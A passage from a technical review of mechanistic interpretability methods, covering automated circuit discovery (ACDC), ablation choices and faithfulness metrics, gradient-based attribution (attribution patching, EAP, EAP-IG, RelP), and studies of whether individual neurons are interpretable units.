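3. Take one edge into the node and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure the KL divergence, which is how far the candidate's probabilities for the next token differ from the full model's. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than τ, remove it permanently. Otherwise put it back.
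5. Repeat for every edge into that node, then move to the next node back, until the search reaches the input.

The condition for removing an edge is

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and human researchers had already found all 68. On the indirect-object task, it found nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed the Negative Name Mover Heads. A lower threshold recovered those, along with many heads that the manual study had not reported. The extra heads may be mistakes by the algorithm or omissions by the humans, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the manual circuits are not a fully reliable standard for judging the algorithm's results.

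ACDC runs another forward pass for every edge it tests. The nine-head search took 8 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) timed six methods on the same task with their software library, CircuitKIT. ACDC took 3,322 seconds, including evaluation, while the others took between 25 and 140 seconds.

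Testing every possible link between individual neurons is impractical. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of MLP neurons in different layers, so testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than three years. Most large studies of neurons therefore estimate the effects from gradients instead.

### When either of two neurons is enough

ACDC also has trouble with redundancy, and so does any search that tests units separately. Suppose that in recipes either M or R is enough for the model to predict "minutes". Writing m and r for the two neurons, with 1 for a clean activation and 0 for a corrupted one, the output is

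OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − m − r)

If the model needed both neurons, the output would be

AND: max(0, m + r − 1)

In a third arrangement, the two contributions simply add up. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes one neuron at a time.

| Arrangement | Clean run | Clean run, one neuron corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, one neuron restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
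| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With OR, either neuron is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one neuron in a clean run therefore has no effect, so this test finds neither M nor R. Restoring either neuron in a corrupted run brings back the answer, so that test finds both. With AND, the answer needs both neurons. Corrupting either one in a clean run destroys the answer, so the first test finds both, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so the second test finds neither. When the neurons' contributions are added together, both tests find both neurons.

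ACDC corrupts edges in a clean run and leaves each rejected edge corrupted while it tests the next. If two neurons form an OR gate, so that either one is enough to produce the output, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The order of the search therefore decides which of the two it finds. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer that they built to contain an OR gate.

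Real redundancy is often less complete than this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving 30% for a researcher to detect. But the remaining effect can be much smaller, as it was when Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads.

Chen and colleagues run the search both by corrupting edges in a clean run and by restoring edges in a corrupted run. They assign an edge to an AND gate if it matters only when corrupted, to an OR gate if it matters only when restored, and to an "ADDER" gate, where contributions add up, if it matters in both cases.

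They checked these labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. For AND gates, removing the second edge did little further damage. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage and removing two did much more. For ADDER gates, the damage grew with each edge removed. Some of these results were inevitable, because an edge gets the OR label only if corrupting it alone had little effect. The greater damage from removing two OR edges is more informative, since the labels did not guarantee it.

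On the indirect-object task, OR gates mostly joined heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class, while AND gates usually joined heads from different classes. This makes sense if OR gates connect substitutes and AND gates connect steps that must work together. Circuits found by searching in both directions were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found only by corrupting clean runs, but removing the circuits from the two-way search damaged the model more.

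The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If one search is stricter than the other, it will miss some additive edges, which then look like AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by making both searches keep the same number of edges, but that doesn't guarantee correct labels. Their scheme also doesn't cover other relations, such as two neurons that cancel each other out when both are active.

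### One circuit, two scores

Even with a fixed circuit, the measured faithfulness depends on what replaces the rest of the model. Seth and colleagues searched for circuits in six models on two tasks, the indirect-object task and the "greater than" task about years. They scored each circuit as

faithfulness = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt)

where y is the task measure, such as the logit difference, for the circuit on its own and for the full model on the corrupted and clean prompts. They calculated y_circuit in two ways: by giving everything outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt, and by setting it to zero.

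| Model | Indirect object, patched | Indirect object, zeroed | Greater than, patched | Greater than, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

All twelve patching scores are at least 0.91, but the scores range from 0.24 to 1.00 when the components outside the circuit are set to zero instead. On the indirect-object task, the circuits in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2 look equally good under patching, but zeroing the other components destroys the performance of only one of them.

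The two scores test different claims. A corrupted prompt shares its grammar and most of its words with the clean one, so the patched components still supply what the prompts have in common, and the circuit needs to supply only the difference. When those components are set to zero instead, the circuit has to produce the answer without that background. The patching scores are also less impressive because these circuits keep about 70% of the components, though they still beat chance. In seven of the twelve cases, a random selection of components of the same size scored zero or less on the task measure.

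Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. They list five choices besides the replacement value, including which token positions to change and whether to intervene on whole components or only on the edges between them. Seven earlier studies they compared all used different combinations. A circuit with 95% faithfulness in one study therefore isn't necessarily better than a circuit with 87% in another.

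A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether the test keeps whole components or only specific edges. A circuit may include only a few of the edges that leave a head, but many tests keep all of them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping them all raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the circuit's edges.

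The replacement value also affects which circuit a search finds. On a task about completing Python documentation, ACDC found a circuit of 98 edges when Conmy and colleagues used corrupted activations as replacements. When they used zeros instead, with the same threshold, it found a circuit of 177 edges, which gave wrong answers much higher scores than correct ones.

### Does ablation only show that a broken model behaves oddly?

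Seth and colleagues also looked for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. The circuit they found scored 0.85 with patching and −2.61 when components were set to zero. They interpreted the negative score as a reversal in which the isolated circuit leans towards complying. But they had set 108 of the model's 364 components to zero at once, which never happens in normal use. The score may therefore have little to do with refusal and mostly reflect how the remaining components respond to input they were not trained to handle.

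Critics raise the same objection to ablation in general, that it can push the model outside its normal range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, warns that breaking a behaviour in this way does not help to locate the circuit. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a library for studying the models that score answers during training, describes zero ablation as outside the normal range by construction.

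Patching reduces this problem, because each replacement value has occurred in a real run, but does not remove it. After a patch, some units have values from one prompt and some have values from another, and there may be no single prompt that produces that combination. Mean ablation has a similar weakness, since a unit's average may be a value that it never takes.

The objection to setting activations to zero is weaker for neurons than for whole attention heads. In a model with ReLU neurons, most neurons are at exactly zero on most inputs, so setting one more to zero is not unusual. The objection still applies to zeroing thousands of neurons that are normally active together.

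A control group helps with the larger interventions. Li and Subramani compare the removal of a circuit with the removal of a random set of units of the same size and type, taken from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If the full model scores 80%, and the score falls to 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. This measure cancels out the damage that removing any set of that size would cause. The control is imperfect because units in the circuit may have larger activations than the random ones, so zeroing them could disturb the model more, whatever their function. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

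The objection doesn't apply when a researcher uses the circuit to predict how the intact model will behave. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, so they repeated the right name as well, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the additional text alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The result supports their claim that the model relies on detecting repeated names, but many different sets of heads could detect them.

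## Gradient estimates of what each neuron contributes

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so patching each one separately at each position of a 20-token prompt takes about 9 million runs. At a thousand runs per second, 300 such prompts would take a month. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Gradients can be used to estimate the effects of all those patches at once.

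### One backward pass for every neuron

Take one neuron and hold everything else in the clean run fixed. The output measure, such as the logit of "minutes" minus the logit of "degrees", is then a function F of that neuron's activation. If the activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, patching measures

effect = F(a) − F(a′)

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve F with its tangent at a:

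F(a′) ≈ F(a) + (a′ − a) × F′(a)

Putting this into the first equation gives the attribution score:

score = (a − a′) × F′(a)

This method, attribution patching, multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output measure. Suppose M has an activation of 3 after "bake for 20" and 0 after "bake at 20", and each extra unit of activation raises the output measure by 0.5. M's score is then (3 − 0) × 0.5 = 1.5.

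The saving comes from backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. It computes each layer's gradients from those of the next layer, starting from the output, so a single backward pass gives F′(a) for every neuron at every position. Attribution patching therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many neurons the model has.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study that scored neurons in this way, points out that a neuron can score high only if its activation differs between the prompts and the prediction is sensitive to that difference. O's activation doesn't differ, because both prompts mention an oven, so attribution patching misses it just as real patching does. Arora and colleagues also use a version with no corrupted prompt, in which a′ is zero. That version would give O a score, because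 it measures everything the neuron's activation contributes, including what the two prompts share.

Researchers usually average scores over many prompts. If a neuron adds 1 to the output measure on half of them and subtracts 1 on the rest, its average score is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging, which stops positive and negative scores from cancelling but no longer shows whether the neuron raises or lowers the output measure.

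### Where the tangent misleads

The estimate is exact if F is a straight line between a′ and a. Suppose instead that the output is

F(a) = min(1, a)

and that a goes from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 2 on the clean one. The true effect is 1 − 0 = 1. But the curve is flat at a = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the score is 2 × 0 = 0. Using the gradient at the corrupted point would not help, because the slope there is 1 and the score would be 2, twice the true effect.

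Integrated gradients, first developed to score a network's inputs, averages the slope along the path between the two points. Multiplying that average by the distance between the points gives the total change. With ten equal steps, the midpoints are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. The slope is 1 at the first five and 0 at the other five, so the average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the true effect of 1. Each midpoint requires another forward and backward pass.

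Kramár and colleagues found saturation of this kind in attention heads, whose attention weights can get stuck near 0 or 1. They recomputed the weights exactly and used the gradient only for the computation that follows. They also found that estimates can be badly wrong when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To address this, they repeated the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the results.

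Both problems can give important units low scores. This is worse than overrating unimportant ones, because a researcher can patch the top-scoring units and discard any that don't matter, but would not normally check the low-scoring ones. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of low-scoring units to put a statistical limit on what the search has missed.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how large the errors were on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, and above 40% in all five models tested on factual recall. One attention head in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task but only the 27th-highest score. The main cause was curvature in the rest of the network rather than in the component itself.

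Zhang and Wang correct for this by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, which depends on the second derivative. In Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on the indirect-object task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall. A single-step correction would not help with min(1, a), since the second derivative at a = 2 is also zero.

The error in gradient estimates for individual neurons depends heavily on the task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) studied layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Reducing the total error in a layer to 1% of the total true effect required patching only the 32 highest-scoring neurons for subject-verb agreement, but 2,416 for the indirect-object task and 5,664 for factual recall.

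They found a way to reduce the error with less computation. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons have the same sign, so they patched a small sample, took the median error and added it to the score of every neuron they had not patched. They used the rest of their 256 patches on the neurons with the highest scores. The error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons.

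In a few models, attribution patching may be too inaccurate for a correction to fix. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, a 2026 study of models that control robots, found no significant correlation between attribution patching and real patching in the model π0.5 (r = 0.09). For one type of change to the input, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the real effect was negative. Researchers who move to a new model should therefore compare some scores with real patches before relying on the rest.

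### Scoring edges: EAP and EAP-IG

A circuit also needs edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to them and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). Corrupting the edge from unit u to a later unit v changes v's input by the change in u's output, and leaves every other unit's input from u alone. The score is therefore

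score(u → v) = (zᵤ − zᵤ′) · ∂F/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ and zᵤ′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The usual three passes supply both parts, so each additional edge costs only one dot product. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

On two of three tasks, EAP matched the circuits that humans had found by hand more closely than ACDC did, although ACDC tests edges with real interventions. More accurate estimates can't explain this result, because when Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with real patching on the Python documentation task, the scores explained only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27) and overstated the effects about twofold. However, inaccurate scores can still rank the right edges near the top.

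Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, asked instead whether EAP's circuits were faithful. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges failed completely. EAP had given too low a score to an edge the task depends on, the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer.

Their alternative, EAP-IG, combines EAP with integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on m inputs along the path from corrupted to clean, and uses the average gradient:

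score(u → v) = (zᵤ − zᵤ′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂(input of v at step k)

Five steps were enough in the EAP-IG experiments. EAP-IG also works when the output measure is KL divergence. Plain EAP can't use this measure because the clean run's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient there is zero.

The calculation for min(1, a) moved one activation and held the others fixed, whereas EAP-IG blends the inputs, which moves all the activations together. This changes the scores for an OR gate, whose output can also be written as min(1, m + r). Corrupting m alone has no effect, and integrated gradients along m's own path also gives 0. If both neurons rise together from 0 to 1, the output climbs until they reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so each neuron's average slope, and therefore its score, is 0.5. EAP-IG thus finds both substitutes, although these scores are wrong as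 estimates of the effect of patching either neuron alone.

This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, even though EAP-IG did not consistently estimate patching effects with less error. EAP-IG's scores did correlate better with the real effects, and they agreed better with real patching about which edges were most important. But on the indirect-object task, with the logit difference as the measure, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores passed 0.8.

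Blending the inputs also takes much less compute than moving one unit at a time. Zhang and Wang estimate that a separate ten-step path for every attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) deals with flat gradients in a single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced it for components, and Arora and colleagues, who had developed the same method concurrently, applied it to individual neurons and the edges between them. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, RelP treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants:

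| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP changes in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The vector divided by a measure of its size | Holds the divisor constant |
| Activation function (SiLU) | x × gate(x), where the gate is between 0 and 1 | Holds the gate constant |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from other positions | Holds the attention weights constant |
| Product of two signals | g × u | Halves the gradient |

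RelP's rule for activation functions also handles saturation. For example, min(1, a) equals a times a gate, and the gate is 0.5 at a = 2. RelP holds the gate constant, so the slope is 0.5 instead of 0, and multiplying it by the input gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the true effect.

The halving rule prevents double counting. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two signals that both depend on the same input. Suppose that, with the gate held constant, the signals are g = 2 and u = 3, so the activation is 6. The gradient for g is 3, so g's score is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for u is 2, so u's score is also 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the activation, and halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. Without this rule, a score computed along a path through ten such layers would be 1,024 times too large. Arora and colleagues prove that, with the rule, the scores of a layer's inputs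 add up to its output when the baseline is zero.

With a different baseline, holding the gate constant can give the wrong answer. If a is 1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, min(1, a) does not change, but RelP still multiplies the difference of 1 by 0.5 and so estimates a change of 0.5. The table compares the methods in both cases.

| Method | Passes for one pair of prompts | Score, a from 0 to 2 (true effect 1) | Score, a from 1 to 2 (true effect 0) |
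|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching | One forward pass per neuron and position | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | Two forward, one backward | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | Ten backward, plus forward passes | 1 | 0 |
| RelP | Two forward, one backward | 1 | 0.5 |

Holding the attention weights constant also has a drawback, because RelP then gives a score of zero to any neuron that affects the output only by changing where later heads attend. This would be a serious omission in the indirect-object circuit, where the S-Inhibition Heads work by redirecting the attention of the Name Mover Heads. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule in their experiments, but Arora and colleagues did.

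Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both fast methods with real patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. These are the correlations for the outputs of whole MLP layers:

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP's gain over attribution patching is very large in GPT-2 but small in Gemma2-2B. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even RelP's correlation is modest. The gain is smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small RelP does slightly worse on them than attribution patching (0.962 against 0.979).

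Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients for scoring neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the scores on 300 pairs of subject-verb sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. Keeping only about 200 neurons chosen with RelP preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and ten backward passes instead of one. RelP's advantage was smaller with some kinds of learned features, and RelP only matched plain EAP on average in a benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLP layers.

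### Edges between neurons

To score an edge between two neurons, Arora and colleagues apply the same idea to the later neuron's activation instead of the model's output. The source's contribution is its activation multiplied by RelP's gradient of the target's activation. They then convert this into a share of the final prediction:

flow(s → t) = (contribution of s to t / activation of t) × score of t

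Suppose M has an activation of 3 and a score of 1.5, and O contributes 1 of those 3 units. The flow from O to M is 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5, so O contributes 0.5 to the output measure through M.

O might also excite a neuron B in a layer between them, and B might excite M. If O adds 1 to M's activation independently of B and another 0.6 through B, its direct effect on M is 1 and its total effect is 1.6. The total effect measures how much M depends on O. But in a graph that also has edges from O to B and from B to M, using the total effect for the edge from O to M would count the route through B twice. To get direct effects, Arora and colleagues block the gradient at all MLP layers between the source and the target. The signal can still travel through attention heads, so "direct" here means only that it doesn't pass through another MLP neuron.

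They tested the edges by starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removing the weakest connections between them. RelP with direct effects reached over 80% faithfulness with about 10% of the candidate edges. At every circuit size, it did better than RelP with total effects and the input-blending form of integrated gradients with ten steps. This suggests the strongest edges carry most of the computation among those neurons. But 10% of the candidates is still tens of thousands of edges, which is far too many to read as an explanation.

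### What a high score leaves unproved

Ranking neurons always produces a top 200, even if those neurons have almost nothing to do with the task. Patching the top scorers one by one shows which of them matter individually, but doesn't show that they form a circuit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn that even accurate estimates of individual effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because effects can change when a researcher intervenes on many units together. Researchers therefore also need to test whether the group as a whole is necessary and sufficient for the task.

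A score also doesn't identify a neuron's role. With a zero baseline, M and O could have the same score even though they are successive steps.

A high score also does not show where a change to the model would work best, because a neuron can contribute heavily to a wrong answer and still be a poor place to correct it. *Mind the Gaps*, a 2026 study of models that write code, ranked neurons by their score for a failure and by how well a small change to their output vectors could repair it. The two rankings agreed moderately, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.53, but the overlap between their top sets averaged only 0.15 to 0.20.

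A neuron's rank can also depend on the method used to score it. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP often select different circuits for the same task.

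## Measurements of whether single neurons are usable units

Even accurate attribution scores explain little if neurons are arbitrary slices of the model's computation. Many researchers came to see neurons this way after the early work on polysemanticity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still reports that single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. In 2026 several groups measured how serious the problem is, and most of them found neurons better than their reputation. But they did not all measure the same thing. Three properties can make neurons look "clean":

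- Few neurons are needed. The model's predictions survive when a researcher switches most neurons off.
- Each neuron has one meaning. Everything that makes it fire, or everything it adds to the residual stream, belongs to a single concept.
- Neurons are predictable. From a description of a neuron, one can work out when it will fire and what changing it will do.

None of these guarantees the others. A neuron that fires on one token in ten thousand might fire for both cathedrals and tax law. A neuron that detects English text has one meaning but is active on half of the model's input. A neuron with a single clear trigger may have hard-to-predict effects, because later layers can respond to the same output differently in different contexts.

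### How many neurons one task needs

Arora and colleagues measured the number of neurons needed, on a standard benchmark of subject-verb agreement. It has four kinds of sentence, each paired with a version in which the subject changes number:

| Sentence type | Prompt and verb | Altered prompt and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
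| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

In the last two types, a noun of the other number can stand between the subject and the verb, so the model can't succeed by agreeing with the nearest noun. The output measure m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. Arora and colleagues scored each circuit C twice:

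faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M ∖ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model, M ∖ C is the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every candidate unit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with every candidate unit ablated, 4.8 for the circuit alone, and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. The circuit then has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05. "Completeness" here has the newer of its two meanings, which measures whether the circuit is necessary.

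The circuit that Arora and colleagues found with RelP came close to perfect on both scores with about 200 neurons, only 0.04% of those in Llama-3.1-8B. The attention heads kept running and the other neurons stayed at their average activations instead of zero, so the rest of the model still contributed. The 200 neurons supplied the information that distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one.

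When Arora and colleagues chose units with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Choosing units with RelP closed the gap. The comparison gave features some help, because their circuits could include an "error term", the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Neurons need no such term. However, a small circuit isn't necessarily one that a person can understand.

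### Why the choice of numbers matters a hundredfold

Earlier studies had reported much larger circuits for neurons, partly because they treated the MLP layer's outputs as the neurons when comparing them with learned features. The last step of an MLP layer, the down-projection, produces these outputs by adding up the neurons' contributions to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, it turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 outputs. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

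Suppose that M, the neuron that promotes "minutes" after a length of time, is the only neuron that matters for a prediction. A circuit made of activations then needs only M. But M's output vector will usually have nonzero entries in nearly all 4,096 coordinates. If M's effect on "minutes" is spread evenly over them, a circuit made of output coordinates that keeps a tenth of them preserves a tenth of the effect. Each coordinate it keeps also includes the contributions of the other 14,335 neurons.

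Arora and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, that the activations are a "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture gives their axes a special status. The activation function acts on each number separately, so the choice of axes affects the result. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the MLP's output. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and have essentially the same model.

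In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream aren't completely arbitrary either. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar response patterns recur along single coordinates in independently trained models. This may be because a coordinate receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so responds to the same things they do.

### How many neurons ordinary text needs

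In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested general text rather than a single grammatical choice like agreement. They studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 most strongly active of these in each layer at each token, and setting the other 92.2% to zero, raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

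Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss was 2.00 before the neurons were removed, it would be 2.058 afterwards, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a small drop for removing so many neurons, but the damage could be concentrated at a few positions. The loss would rise by the same amount if the right token became about 330 times less likely at 1% of positions and nothing changed at the others.

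*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense, meaning they have no router and run every neuron on every token. Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

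| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number matters more than the share for anyone who wants to explain a prediction in full, and its rise makes that harder. Some of the rise may come from the test, because larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller allowed increase. The test allows an increase of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0.

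inneratom-ai also recounted the result for Goodfire's model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are included in the count, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the figure down to 12%.

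Arora and colleagues' count of 200 neurons and Gemma's 286,000 are compatible because the tasks differ. Choosing between "is" and "are" leaves most of the model's knowledge unused, whereas keeping the loss low requires preserving the probabilities of every possible next token. The methods differ too. The two larger studies replaced neurons' values with zero, which Arora and colleagues did not. The larger studies also kept the most active neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues picked neurons by their estimated effect on the verb. A strongly active neuron may have no effect that matters. D, for instance, fires after every number without affecting "minutes". Selecting neurons by their effects might therefore reduce the larger counts.

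A small circuit does not require most neurons to be inactive. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that a typical neuron in Gemma-2-2B is active above a threshold 10% to 25% of the time, yet small sets of neurons can determine the output. These neurons often had general roles, such as selecting an answer or suppressing common tokens, that did not correspond to a clear concept.

### Counting meanings

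A neuron that fires on many different texts may still have a single function. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and how later neurons used its output, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Two firings in very different texts belong to the same mode if the computation around them is similar. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal importance. One neuron, for example, deals with Colorado and has a rare extra mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

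In a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced. An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. This works only if the layer in question represents concepts along the same directions as the last layer. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, the J-lens instead estimates how a small change to the residual stream would affect the output after passing through all the remaining layers. For an output vector v, the reading is

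token scores = U × J × v

where J is a matrix that converts a small change at that layer into the resulting change at the last layer, and U is the unembedding matrix.

The approach can make a puzzling neuron look simple. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

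The 99% figure covers what a neuron contributes on a particular occasion. The same neuron might contribute something else on another, so the figure doesn't show that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. For example, a neuron's activation in these models can be positive or negative, so it can add its output vector on some prompts and subtract it on others, and adding and subtracting the vector may promote unrelated words. The J-lens is also a first-order approximation, so it shares the weaknesses of other gradient-based methods.

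Shone and Dunlap found that when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is evidence against the common objection that neurons in different layers are hard to compare because the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer. Another common objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, turned out to be true, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, but a researcher still has to find the group, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

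### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Much of this work appeared during an argument over *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had co-written *Zoom In*. In the essay, Cammarata retracted part of the case against neurons that he had helped to make. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two clean poles.

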